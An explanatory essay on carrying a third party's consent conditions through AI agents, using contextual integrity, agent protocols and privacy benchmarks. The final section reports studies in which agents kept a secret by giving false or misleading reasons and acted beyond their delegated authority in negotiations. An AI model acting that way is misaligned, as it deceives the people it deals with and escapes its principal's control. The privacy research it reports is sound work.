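# Tracking consent as information about other people passes between AI agents

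## What does it mean for consent to travel with information?

People usually share personal information on conditions. Someone who tells a manager about an illness so that the manager can plan around it expects the rest of the office not to hear, and assumes the matter will be forgotten once it stops being relevant. Consent travels with the information if those conditions stay attached to it and bind each new holder. Database researchers worked on storing purpose and consent with the data long before AI agents existed, as *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) recounts. An agent is a program built on a language model that reads information, calls tools and sends messages to carry out a task. Agents make the problem harder because they may shorten, store and forward a remark several times before any person sees it again.

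Suppose Maya tells Tom, who is organising a work trip, that she is pregnant and allergic to nuts. She lets him tell the hotel what its kitchen needs to know, but he may not tell their colleagues and should forget both facts after the trip. Tom passes this on to his AI assistant, which stores it and briefs a second agent that plans the trip. The planning agent writes to the hotel's agent about meals and drafts an itinerary for the whole group.

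### Maya's two facts as a permission record

Tom is the user, the person the assistant acts for. Maya is the subject, the person the information is about. She is also the source, because she supplied it. The source and subject can easily be different people. If another colleague, Priya, had let the pregnancy slip to Tom, Priya would be the source and Maya would still be the subject, but Maya would have had no chance to set conditions. Either way, the assistant holds third-party information, because it works for Tom and the facts concern someone else.

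A permission record is data kept with a piece of information to show who the information is about, where it came from and what its holders may do with it. Maya's record is below, with the places where each field can be lost.

| Field | Nut allergy | Pregnancy | Where the field can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Allergic to nuts | Pregnant | Summary, which may blur it to "special diet" |
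| Subject | Maya | Maya | Tool call for a group booking; summary |
| Source | Maya | Maya | Prompt; message, where the sending agent takes her place; memory |
| Purpose | Safe meals on this trip | Safe meals on this trip | Tool call; message; summary; memory |
| Permitted recipients | Tom and the agents he uses for the trip; the hotel. Not colleagues | Tom and the agents he uses for the trip. Not colleagues | All five: prompt, tool call, message, summary, memory |
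| Expiry | End of the trip | End of the trip | All five, with the worst effects in memory |
| Other conditions | Tell the hotel only what the kitchen needs; delete afterwards | Give the hotel the foods to avoid, without the reason; delete afterwards | All five |

Some of these entries depend on how Maya's words are interpreted. "What its kitchen needs" could include the pregnancy itself or only the foods to avoid. The record uses the narrower reading, because a kitchen can leave out raw fish and unpasteurised cheese without knowing why. In the record, permission for Tom also covers the agents working for him on this trip, but Maya said nothing about software and might well dispute this. Setting the expiry also takes a decision, because "after the trip" has to become a date, and that date has to change if the trip is rescheduled.

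### How agents call tools and message each other

Inside an agent, a language model runs in a loop. The model receives a text, called the prompt, containing its instructions and the information the surrounding program has gathered. It produces an action, the program carries it out, and the result goes into the next prompt. Lahjouji and Colaco identify four abilities that matter for privacy: using tools, keeping a memory, planning, and working with other agents. A filter on a chatbot's final answer could provide much of the privacy protection, but an agent can also leak information through its queries, the results it gets back, its tool arguments, its messages and its memory.

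A tool is a function outside the model, such as a calendar search or a hotel booking form. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language-model applications to data and services. A sample call published by the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the standard, contains the tool's name, its arguments, and the name and version of the calling program, but no entry for conditions on later use. Under the consent principles in the protocol's specification, an application must get the user's explicit consent before exposing user data to a server or sending it elsewhere. These principles concern the user's consent, so Tom could approve every step and satisfy them while breaking all of Maya's conditions. According to the specification, the protocol also cannot enforce the principles itself, and enforcement is left to developers.

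A companion standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), covers messages between agents. Its version 1.0 dates from March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the standard's four main objects: a card that advertises what an agent can do, a task, a message, and an artifact, which is whatever the task produced. The standard treats the other agent as opaque, so Tom's assistant can see the hotel agent's card and the progress of the task, but not the agent's tools or memory. If the hotel's agent agrees to delete the record of Maya's allergy after checkout, Tom's assistant cannot inspect that agent's memory to check.

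### Where the conditions drop out

Some conditions of Maya's consent may be lost before any agent acts. Tom types "Maya's pregnant and allergic to nuts, please sort out food with the hotel", which leaves out that colleagues must not be told and when the information should be forgotten. Even if Tom includes everything, the assistant still has to fill in the booking tool. It can enter "no nuts" in the box for dietary notes, but the tool has no box for purpose or expiry.

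Messages have slightly more room. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a guide from a project that builds identity software for agents, lists the fields of an A2A message: identifiers for the message, its context and task, the sender's role, the content, references to other tasks, a list of extensions, and a free-form metadata map. None is for purpose, onward recipients or expiry. A developer could put Maya's record in the metadata as an extension. This would make it a simple sticky policy, which is a machine-readable set of conditions bound to data so that the two travel together. But the record would have no effect at the hotel unless the hotel's agent supported the same extension.

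A2A lets an agent stop in the middle of a task and ask for authorisation. The request passes up the chain of agents until it reaches someone who can decide. Here that is Tom, because Maya is not on the chain. The standard leaves open what his answer would cover, how long it would last and how he could revoke it.

Summaries cause a subtler kind of loss. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) notes that a summary may merge facts with an approval, so that nobody can tell which source supports which statement or what the approver approved. Suppose the planning agent condenses a long exchange to "Maya: pregnant, nut allergy. Tom OK'd sharing with hotel." A second round of condensing could give "Maya: pregnant, nut allergy, OK to share". Every part of that line comes from the original exchange, but the permission is now far wider than anything Maya gave.

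Memory then preserves whatever is left. In *Judging Before Propagation*, Wu, Delattre and Cao (2026) model multi-agent privacy using memory items with three parts: a subject, an attribute and a value. Maya's would be *Maya, health, pregnant*. Their system keeps its rules about recipients in the workflow plan, but the item has no source, purpose or expiry. If a different agent retrieves it a year later to plan another trip, nothing in the item shows that Tom should have forgotten it. If Maya withdraws her permission halfway through, someone also has to find every such copy.

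### Access is not use

Most existing protection applies when a program gains access to data. When Tom connects the assistant to his mailbox, he probably does so through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give another program access to an account without sharing the password (*Overlaying Governance*, 2026). The program receives an access token that grants scopes, which are permissions defined in advance for a kind of operation, such as reading a profile or listing contacts (*Beyond OAuth*, 2026). A scope permits that kind of operation whatever task the user has in mind.

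If the assistant's token allows it to read Tom's mail and send mail in his name, then the token allows it to read Maya's message in his inbox, write to the hotel about nuts, and tell the whole team that Maya is pregnant. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a review of agent security, gives the example of a permission to read email, which an agent can use to summarise meeting notes or to retrieve password-reset links. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) attributes the problem to combinations of permitted actions. An agent that may read a database and send email can leak the database, and a check that ignores the agent's earlier actions cannot distinguish the leak from ordinary work.

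Zhou and Zhang argue that permission to read a document need not include authority to transmit it, so a workflow needs a separate decision at each boundary that information crosses. They also show how a correct rule can be lost between the user's approval and its enforcement, even when no component malfunctions. For example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the written policy records both the content and the recipient. But the system then issues a credential that grants general permission to send mail. The mail service checks only that the credential is genuine, so it would also deliver the summary to Bob.

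Their condition for avoiding this is α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧. Here P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that put it into practice, and E gives all the effects those controls would allow. α restates those effects in the policy's terms, as specific content going to a specific recipient. Every restated effect must fall within ⟦P⟧, the set of things the policy permits. Tom's setup fails because his token would allow a message to colleagues, which Maya's conditions don't permit.

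Access control is still useful here. If the assistant gives the planning agent a list of foods to avoid without mentioning the pregnancy, the planning agent can't repeat that information, though it could guess. But some agent has to have the information to work out the list, and the limits on that agent have to cover how it uses the information.

### How other people get into an assistant's data

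Maya has never used Tom's assistant. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls a person in her position a non-user. This scoping review, a survey meant to map a field, covers 58 studies up to September 2026 and finds five ways an assistant built around one person comes to involve others.

Three of the routes involve people who deal directly with an assistant. Several people may share an assistant, an account or a saved conversation. An assistant may contact other people, or their agents, on its user's behalf. Finally, separate users may depend on the same underlying system. In one case in the review, two people ran the same application in separate sessions on a server whose cache did not distinguish between them.

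The other two routes bring in information about people who are not using an assistant. In one, the information is in the user's emails, messages, calendars and documents, or in the briefing that the user gives the assistant. Maya's information entered this way. In the other, microphones and cameras record people through meeting note-takers, wearable devices and headsets. If she had told Tom in a meeting with an AI note-taker running, her information would have entered by this route, and her conditions would be somewhere in a transcript.

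There is little research on Maya's route. Of the 123 instances of someone becoming involved that the review classifies, 8 came through information in a user's data, 15 through sensing, and 100 through direct involvement. Chen and colleagues warn that their counts reflect what the literature covers, not how often anything happens. Nearly every mailbox contains a lot of information about other people, so the low count for this route probably reflects where researchers have looked more than how rare it is. Remedies are scarce across all five routes. Of the 118 risks in the review, 32 had a response that someone had built or tested, 70 had only a proposal, and 16 had neither.

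Chen and colleagues recommend that assistants keep an explicit link between each person and the information attributed to them when summarising, storing and retrieving it. This is close to a permission record, and they acknowledge that it requires the system to store more data about identifiable people, perhaps for longer. Maya's own record has this problem, since any colleague who can open an entry that reads "pregnant, not for colleagues" learns the secret.

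### Direct, transitive and cumulative disclosure

Wu and colleagues distinguish three ways a group of agents can disclose too much. Their categories build on contextual integrity, the theory that sharing information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the social context the information came from.

In a direct disclosure, the transfer itself is inappropriate. For example, a colleague asks Tom's assistant why Maya is skipping the wine tasting, and the assistant answers that she is pregnant. Checking that message alone could prevent the disclosure, if the consent record is still available.

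A transitive disclosure occurs when information is shared properly at first but later reaches someone who should not have it. The planning agent tells the hotel's agent about the nut allergy, as Maya allowed. The hotel's agent then includes the allergy in a booking confirmation that it sends to the whole group. A checker that looked only at the message to the hotel would find nothing wrong. Wu and colleagues ran 144 test cases built from 48 invented workflows. With no protection in place, transitive disclosures were the largest of the three groups.

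Cumulative disclosure means that several permitted disclosures together reveal something that should have stayed hidden. The planning agent circulates the list for the wine tasting on Monday and the list for the thermal baths on Wednesday, both without Maya's name. Colleagues are allowed to see both lists, and one of them guesses from the two together that she is pregnant. Neither list mentions the pregnancy, so a consent record attached to that fact would not have been checked, however faithfully it had travelled. To catch this, a system needs a history of what each recipient has already received, and Wu and colleagues' design keeps one for every agent in the workflow.

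## When is it appropriate to pass on what someone else shared?

Calling a disclosure direct, transitive or cumulative implies that somebody learned something they should not have, and that judgement needs a standard. Wu and colleagues took theirs from contextual integrity, a theory that goes back to Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Nissenbaum, a philosopher of information technology, argued that each area of social life has its own norms about who may tell what to whom, and that surveillance violates privacy when it breaks them. She applied this to surveillance in public, where many people assumed that anyone who can be seen has no privacy left to lose.

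On this view, privacy does not require secrecy. Tenants show landlords their finances and patients describe their symptoms to doctors without losing any privacy, because those flows are appropriate. Likewise, Maya loses no privacy when Tom's assistant tells the hotel about her nut allergy, provided the message fits the norms.

### The five parameters of a flow

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes every such norm with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. In the message to the hotel, Tom's assistant is the sender, the hotel is the recipient, Maya is the subject, and the type of information is a food allergy. The transmission principle is roughly "with Maya's consent, for her meals on this trip".

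Whether it is appropriate to pass on information depends partly on the roles of the sender, the recipient and the person it is about. Maya told Tom because he was organising the trip. If she had told him as a friend, he might have been expected to confide something in return, which no patient expects of a doctor. The type of information matters just as much. In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum (2007) gives the example of asking about someone's marital status, which is normal on a date but out of place when interviewing a candidate for bank manager.

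*Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015) compares the transmission principle to a sluicegate. A mortgage applicant signs a waiver, and the credit bureau then sends the bank a credit report. Without the waiver, sending the bank the same report would be improper. A description of an information flow is ambiguous if it omits any of the five parameters. "Tom shared Maya's allergy" omits the recipient, so it could mean that he told the kitchen or that he told the office.

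None of the five parameters covers what the recipient does with the information afterwards, although Maya's record has a field for purpose. The computer scientist Anupam Datta urged Nissenbaum to add "use" as a parameter, because it appears so often in American health and finance rules. By 2019 Nissenbaum was increasingly persuaded. She was thinking of company takeovers, in which the buyer can acquire data that the company it bought could never properly have sent it.

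### Consent as one condition among several

Consent is one of several transmission principles, along with confidentiality, notice, reciprocity, sale and legal compulsion, so a flow can be proper without it. When a family doctor refers a patient to a specialist, the medical history goes too. HIPAA, the main American law on health privacy, lets a provider disclose health information for treatment. This clause depends on the purpose of the disclosure and does not mention the patient's agreement. *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) uses it as a standard example of a permission. Nissenbaum goes further and accepts that doctors may sometimes have to report a communicable disease to public health officials against the patient's wishes, because preventing contagion is one of the purposes of healthcare.

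When a norm does require consent, the consent may have to come from someone other than the person the information is about. Parents consent for their children, for example. Under a HIPAA rule that Nissenbaum cites, a patient may see her own psychotherapy notes only if her psychiatrist approves, even though she is both the subject and the recipient.

A flow of information can also be improper even when the person it describes consents. Suppose a voter agrees to let her employer watch her fill in her ballot. The secret ballot protects her from pressure, but Nissenbaum argues that it also protects democratic elections, which depend on people voting as they really prefer. Her consent isn't enough to waive that protection, because other people rely on it too.

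Consent may also be too poorly informed to count for much. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that clearer privacy policies would not fix notice and consent on the web, because people cannot grasp all the relevant facts when they agree. Similarly, when Maya agreed that Tom could tell the hotel, she did not know that his assistant would store her words and brief a second agent.

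### Writing the norms in logic

A program needs a more exact standard than "appropriate". *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2006) turned part of the theory into a formal logic. Its norms can refer to the person the information is about, and to what people did earlier or must do later. The access-control systems of the time did this much less well. *Understanding and Protecting Privacy* (Datta, Blocki and colleagues, 2011) developed the logic further.

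In the model, participants hold roles and send each other messages. Both papers call the participants agents, whether they are people, organisations or programs. The sender tags each message with the types of information it carries and the person each item is about. A message adds to what its recipient knows, and participants can gain or lose roles over time. A trace is the resulting history, in which states and actions alternate. In our example, the trace begins with only Maya and Tom knowing about the allergy. Tom writes to his assistant, so the assistant knows too, and the assistant then writes to the hotel. A policy determines which traces respect privacy.

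Policies contain two kinds of norm. A positive norm says that a transmission *may* happen *if* some condition holds, like the HIPAA clause on treatment. A negative norm says that it may happen *only if* some condition holds, like the HIPAA requirement that a patient authorise most disclosures of psychotherapy notes. If φ⁺ stands for the positive norms that apply to a message and φ⁻ for the negative ones, the policy allows the message exactly when

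(φ⁺₁ ∨ … ∨ φ⁺ₙ) ∧ (φ⁻₁ ∧ … ∧ φ⁻ₘ)

is true, where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". At least one positive norm must hold, and so must every negative norm. A single failed negative norm therefore outweighs any number of permissions. DeYoung and colleagues wrote out all the parts of HIPAA that deal with transmitting information, along with those of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), which covers financial information, and found that this order of precedence matched what the laws intend.

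A condition can also be a provision, which concerns what happened before the information is shared. Under GLBA, for example, a bank can share a customer's details with an outside company only if it has given her a chance to refuse and she has not done so. An obligation concerns what must happen afterwards. If a hospital lists an unconscious patient in its directory, it must give her the chance to object once that becomes practicable.

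In the logic, every event carries a time, so that a program can compare them. Datta and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified medical rule. If p₁ sends p₂ a message m containing health information about q at time τ, then the following must hold:

(inrole(p₂, doctorOf(q), τ) ∧ purp(m, treatment)) ∨ ∃τ′ (τ′ < τ ∧ consents(q, this transmission, τ′))

The rule is satisfied if the recipient is q's doctor at that time and the purpose is treatment, or if q consented at some earlier time τ′. A consent that q had since withdrawn would also satisfy it, so Maya's norms need an extra condition.

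### Three messages from Tom's assistant

"Tom's assistant may tell the hotel" then becomes two positive and four negative norms:

- **P1.** The assistant may send the hotel Maya's nut allergy, or a list of foods she avoids without the reason, if the purpose is safe meals on this trip.
- **P2.** It may send either of Maya's facts to an agent that Tom is using for the trip, if the purpose is the same.
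- **N1.** It may send information about Maya's health only if the recipient is not a colleague, or an agent working for a colleague, other than Tom.
- **N2.** It may do so only if the trip has not ended.
- **N3.** It may do so only if Maya gave permission earlier and has not withdrawn it.
- **N4.** It may do so only if the recipient deletes the information after the trip.

N3 is a provision and N4 an obligation. Suppose the assistant considers three messages a week before departure:

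| Message | Positive norms | Negative norms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the hotel's agent: "Maya is allergic to nuts" | P1 holds | N1 to N3 hold; N4 is still open | May go, with deletion owed |
| To the hotel's agent: "Maya is pregnant, so no raw fish" | Neither holds | N1 to N3 hold; N4 is still open | Blocked |
| To the agent of Dan, a colleague whom Tom has asked to book restaurants: "Maya is allergic to nuts" | P2 holds | N1 fails | Blocked |

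The message about the pregnancy fails because no norm permits it, even though none specifically forbids it. P2 permits the message to Dan's agent because Tom is using that agent for the trip, but N1 rules it out because the agent works for a colleague.

The allergy message is acceptable for now, but nobody can yet know whether the hotel will delete it. Barth and colleagues, as described by Datta and colleagues, defined two levels of compliance. An action is weakly compliant if it meets every present requirement, and strongly compliant if it is also still possible to satisfy the whole policy in the future. If the hotel has to keep all guest correspondence for seven years, the message is only weakly compliant, because the assistant has taken on an obligation that the hotel cannot meet.

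Under one GLBA clause, a company that receives customer data from a bank may generally pass it to another outside company only if the bank could lawfully have sent it there directly. To express this rule, DeYoung and colleagues needed a logic in which a norm can refer to the policy that contains it. Applying the rule to the hotel would stop its agent from putting Maya's allergy in the group's booking confirmation, because N1 bars Tom's assistant from telling colleagues about it. But the hotel's agent would have to know Tom's norms, and contextual integrity becomes harder to apply as the chain of agents grows.

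Maya's own words don't cover everything either. Suppose she eats a nut by mistake and collapses at dinner, and a paramedic asks Tom's assistant about her medical history. These norms would wrongly require the assistant to refuse, because a paramedic is neither the hotel nor an agent working for Tom. The policy needs another positive norm for clinicians treating her. It also needs exceptions to N3, because she can't give permission, and to N4, because clinicians keep records. Laws contain many exceptions like this. HIPAA's rule on psychotherapy notes, for instance, exempts the therapist who wrote them when using them for treatment. Maya never said anything about paramedics, so the norm has to come from what people generally accept in a medical emergency.

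### Which conditions a program can check

Datta and colleagues separate objective conditions, which a computer could have the information to check, from subjective ones, which it normally couldn't. Roles are objective if there is a staff directory, times if there is a log, and earlier consent if someone recorded it. Purpose is subjective, and so is belief, which matters surprisingly often. For example, HIPAA lets a hospital tell the police about a patient's death if it suspects a crime, but that suspicion isn't recorded in any database.

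Their logic therefore gives each basic statement one of three values: true, false or unknown. A statement may be unknown because it needs human judgement, because it concerns the future, or because the relevant records are out of reach. If Tom's assistant can't access the staff directory, N1 is unknown. N4 is unknown until the trip is over. P1 depends on purpose, which takes human judgement, so a strict checker could not mark even the allergy message as permitted without help. The assistant knows what task Tom gave it, which is good evidence about why it is writing, but it has much weaker evidence about why the hotel might want to keep the answer.

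DeYoung and colleagues made a preliminary estimate that 12 of 15 GLBA clauses, but only 47 of 84 HIPAA clauses, could be enforced with little or no auditing of individual transmissions. For the rest, they relied on people checking logs afterward. An assistant working with ordinary prose would probably do worse, because their model assumes that senders tag their messages correctly. "No wine, raw fish or soft cheese for Maya" could be tagged *foods to avoid* or *pregnancy*, and whether the policy allows the message to be passed on depends on which tag is used.

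Someone also has to supply the norms. Hospitals and courts have written rules, but Nissenbaum points out that explicit norms cover only a fraction of the flows in daily life. In *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016), Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues asked more than 450 people about flows in a university, such as whether a professor may give a student's grade to a teaching assistant, under conditions that included having asked the student's permission. Their system turned sufficiently popular answers into rules that a program could check, and a theorem prover could then look for chains of permitted messages that broke a broader rule. The method records what most people accept, which is a reasonable place to start with nut allergies but less reassuring for someone whose circumstances make an ordinary disclosure dangerous.

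### Whose permission counts?

So far Maya has been both source and subject. Suppose Priya accidentally tells Tom that Maya is pregnant, then says he can tell anyone. Tom's assistant records that Priya, the source, has given him permission to share the news, but that Maya, the subject, has not said whether he may.

The legal philosopher Charles Fried defined privacy as "the control we have over information about ourselves" (quoted in Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*). Priya's permission doesn't count under that definition, because the information is about Maya. This view is appealing because Maya will have to live with the consequences. But a general right of control would also protect people who shouldn't have it. An employee would need a bullying manager's consent to tell her union about him. Nissenbaum objects that this account treats one transmission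 principle as the whole of privacy. The rule is also hard to follow in practice, because Tom can't ask Maya's permission without revealing that Priya talked.

The communication scholar Sandra Petronio gives a different account in her theory of communication privacy management, set out at length in *Boundaries of Privacy* (2002). She observes that people think of private information as something they own, and that telling a confidant makes that person a co-owner. The two then share a boundary around the information and work out rules about who else may know, how much they may hear, and how far either can decide alone. Petronio uses the term "boundary turbulence" for what happens when the rules are unclear or someone breaks them. The theory describes Maya and Tom well, including the vagueness of "what its kitchen needs".

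The theory helps less with Priya and Tom. Maya is still the original owner, and Priya has presumably broken a rule they shared, but Tom never agreed on any rules with Maya. He and Priya could agree on how to handle news of the pregnancy without her. The theory explains how people manage shared secrets and why they fall out over them. It was not designed to determine whose wishes should prevail when co-owners disagree, and an assistant with conflicting instructions needs to know that.

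Nissenbaum argues that the answer depends on the context. Sender and subject are separate parameters, and neither one's permission settles the matter by itself. In most workplaces a pregnant woman decides when to announce her pregnancy, so Tom should not pass the news on, whatever Priya says. The employee can report her manager because complaints procedures exist for that purpose. When a new practice conflicts with an established norm, Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of the norm, then compares the two in terms of the interests of the people affected, general moral and political values, and the purposes of the context.

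But people disagree about what the context is. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a 2025 article by the law professor Diamantis, uses web search as an example. Nissenbaum compares a person using a search engine to a researcher in a library. Diamantis suggests that Google would probably describe the same person as a consumer of its service or a product for its advertisers, and each description is accurate in its way. The later levels of the analysis bring in freedom, efficiency, security, democracy and other values without ranking them. He expects companies to gain from this in court over the long run, because any practice that survives a challenge can become an established norm that later judges consult.

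Nissenbaum had answered the related charge that her theory favours the status quo by saying that a broken norm signals a possible wrong but does not prove one. She has also conceded that some norms may be entrenched because they suit the powerful. Neither point gives a judge a way to rank the values. Diamantis does not defend an alternative theory and allows that the others may be worse.

His worry applies directly to Tom's assistant. Maya would call her conversation with Tom a confidence between colleagues. Their employer might call it trip administration, and the hotel might call it customer service. If the assistant chooses among these descriptions, it does so while working for Tom.

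Even so, Priya's permission alone does not justify telling the office under any of the three accounts. An assistant can act on this shared conclusion without deciding which account is right, as long as its record shows who supplied the fact and who set each condition. It could then treat Maya's permission as missing and rely only on norms that don't require it, such as the one for paramedics. Who could legally consent on her behalf is a separate question.

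### Information inferred from other information

Perhaps nobody told Tom, and his assistant concluded that Maya is pregnant because she asked for no raw fish and is skipping the wine tasting. No person shared this information, so nobody set conditions on passing it on.

Nissenbaum discusses a similar case, in which the American retailer Target analysed customers' purchases to identify those who were pregnant. She pictures data as a food chain, where facts higher up are derived from facts lower down. Companies commonly assume that the norms for the lower facts also apply to the facts derived from them, so a shop entitled to know about someone's vitamins is entitled to whatever it can infer from them. Many people instinctively reason in the opposite direction, that if pregnancy is private, perhaps the shop should handle information about the vitamins with more care.

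Nissenbaum rejects both as general rules. The strength of an inference shows how likely its conclusion is to be true, but has no bearing on who ought to receive it. She compares this to making a fertiliser bomb, which nobody would defend because each ingredient is harmless. The danger of the bomb can still be a reason to regulate an ingredient, and in 2011 the American government proposed registering people who buy large amounts of ammonium nitrate. Personal information is sometimes treated the same way. Americans came to support tighter limits on social security numbers once it was clear how useful they were for fraud.

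The guess made by Tom's assistant therefore falls under the norms for pregnancy, even though the assistant used only meal requests. It should not mention the guess to colleagues or the hotel. Whether the meal requests also need stricter handling is harder to answer, and depends on who will see them and what those people could work out. Nissenbaum acknowledges that the type of information may no longer be a reliable basis for limits when so much can be inferred from so little. She and several colleagues were working on an additional idea, origin, to cover such cases. A record that included origin could keep the assistant's guess linked to the meal requests that prompted it.

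## Do AI agents keep to sharing limits when they are only told them?

Maya's conditions are that Tom's assistant not tell colleagues and tell the hotel only what its kitchen needs. The easiest way to give the assistant these conditions is to type them into its prompt, which requires no changes to other software. But the model processes them like any other text in the prompt, and nothing outside the model blocks a message that breaks them. Researchers have tested this approach on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases, and found that agents usually finish the task but often break the limits along the way.

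### Pressure to finish the task

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) gave agents a secret and had other agents press them about it. In their simulated company, the personal agents of four employees divide up two tasks over Slack. Private messages show that two of the employees, Alice and Carol, refuse to work with Bob because of repeated harassment, but one of them has to take the task he is on. Every agent has instructions not to "reveal or even hint at something" its employee shared privately, but the agent chairing the discussion keeps asking for "the actual obstacle".

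The main experiment ran seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, ten times each, with two agents of interest per run. Of those 140 agents, 135 tried to keep their own user away from Bob, and 41 of those revealed that she wanted to avoid him. Taraz and colleagues counted an agent as revealing this if it said that Bob, or working with him, was the reason. Most of the disclosures went into a channel that Bob reads, though only five agents mentioned the harassment or a threat to quit.

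The agents usually started with a correct view of what to keep private. Taraz and colleagues read the reasoning of 38 agents that disclosed the secret anyway, and in every case something procedural had prompted the disclosure, such as a looming deadline, a proposed coin toss or a direct yes-or-no question. Before posting, agents tended to check their messages for names and incidents, but not for what a reader could infer. For example, "The pairing on that ticket is a hard constraint for me" passes that check, but Bob can still work out what it means.

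The wording of the instruction made a large difference. With no confidentiality instruction, 71% of agents disclosed the preference. The standard instruction cut this to 29%, and a stronger, more specific one to 1%. However, many agents kept the secret by misleading people. Under the standard instruction, 107 of the 135 gave false or misleading reasons, for example that Alice was especially well suited to the other task. The share of agents that avoided deception fell from 38% with no instruction to about 20% with either version. Tom's assistant could protect Maya in the same way, by inventing a work call that clashes with the wine tasting, but she asked for discretion and never agreed to have lies told about her. These figures all come from one scenario, so they may not hold in other workplaces.

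Agents in *Trilemma* had no good option, but those in *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) could ask for permission. The paper's benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has agents negotiate refunds, bills and sales for a simulated person, whose instructions may include asking before sharing certain documents, such as pay stubs. The agent can ask that person privately at any point, but this uses one of its ten turns. Across 17 open-weight models, agents exceeded their authority in 2% to 23% of negotiations.

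That range counts both sharing a protected document without asking and accepting a deal that needed approval. Only 28% of the situations included a protected document, so the range doesn't show how often agents shared one when they had the chance. It was possible to follow the rules, though. A simple program with no language model never exceeded its authority and handled 92% of cases correctly, although Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the scenarios were built. Liu ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and none had more than 120 billion parameters, so larger models may do better.

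### Misjudging what belongs where

An agent under no pressure still has to decide which facts a task needs and who may see them. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tests this in workplaces where several users share one system. Its 265 scenarios involve decisions such as assigning work or discharging a hospital patient. Each fact has one label for whether the decision needs it and another for which users may see it. A system commits a violation if it uses a fact the decision doesn't need or exposes any fact to the wrong user. Every task can be solved correctly without either violation.

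Eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, ran with a strong instruction to protect privacy. When a single agent held everyone's information, it passed on an average of 36.8% of the facts it should have left out. GPT-6 Astra passed on the least, at 19.3%, while Fable 5.1 passed on 40.3%. Giving each user a separate agent lowered the average to 19.0%, but those agents also missed more of the facts they needed. Fable 5.1 gathered 98.7% of the necessary facts with a single agent and 67.5% with separate agents. Depending on the model, between 10% and 34% of the facts that a user should not have seen still reached that user's agent.

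These rates are somewhat harsh because Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario three times and counted a fact as leaked if it leaked in any run. They also examined the notes an agent gathered before deciding, so some leaked facts may never have appeared in a final answer.

Results for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, help explain the failures. The single agent leaked only 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to a fact it needed, such as the medical appointment that explains why someone is busy at ten. It leaked 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision. Maya's pregnancy is the reason for half of her food list, so an agent arranging her meals is likely to treat it as part of the task.

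Agents can also misjudge whose information it is. In *Trilemma*, Alice had told a colleague privately that she was unprepared for the task she wanted. The strongest confidentiality instruction almost eliminated disclosures about Bob, but 16% of agents still revealed that Alice was unprepared. The information about Bob came from the same private conversation, but the agents treated Alice's lack of preparation as ordinary work information about their own user, which they could share.

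### What final answers hide

Another agent on the same job can easily look like a safe recipient. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to a second agent, which was only supposed to verify something. The appointment confirmation it returned contained no sign of the leak, so someone who checked only the confirmation would have missed it.

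The benchmark tests five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario has 29 sensitive fields. The task needs three of them, and passing on any other counts as a leak. In teams of agents, final outputs leaked in 27.2% of runs and messages between agents leaked in 68.8%. Counting outputs, messages and shared memory together, 68.9% of runs leaked somewhere. So in roughly 42% of runs, information leaked inside the system but not in the final output.

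The definition is strict, because a message can count as a leak even if no person outside the system sees it. El Yagoubi and colleagues defend this by arguing that other people may later read logs and stored messages, and that laws such as HIPAA limit internal sharing too. Half of their scenarios also include an attack, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use.

Newer models seem to do better. In the *PiSAs* tests with one agent per user, GPT-5.6 Sol leaked 9.9% of the unneeded facts in messages between agents. But this is a share of facts, while the *AgentLeak* figure is a share of runs with at least one leak, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. Adding memory cut leakage in messages to 6.4%, mainly because the agents sent fewer of them. Exposure to the wrong users went up, as the agents read one another's information from a shared store.

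### When the group around the agent changes

Agents also respond to how other agents behave. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) built an imitation of Reddit for 2,533 agents running on three versions of GPT-5. Each agent had an invented user with a profile of about 97 facts. The agents posted freely for 25 simulated days, and GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the three versions, compared each post with the profile of that agent's user to check for leaked facts. Agents leaked in 12.8% of replies that followed a leaking reply, compared with 1.6% of those that followed a clean one.

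Priyanshu and colleagues interpret this as contagion, with agents copying one another, but the forums' topics could explain some of it. More than 16% of posts in the introductions forum contained leaks, compared with under 2% in some technical forums, so leaks would cluster in certain threads even if no agent copied another. They also acknowledge that their figures may be too high. The largest category of leaks was general identity, and some of those would be normal in an introductions forum.

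A second experiment placed one agent at a time in a frozen copy of the site. Most versions of the copy included planted popular posts in which other agents chatted about their users' private lives. Some of the agents being tested were instructed not to disclose private information. This instruction cut the number of leaking posts by about four-fifths for GPT-5 (from 2,296 to 482), but only by about one-fifth for GPT-4o (from 2,624 to 2,102).

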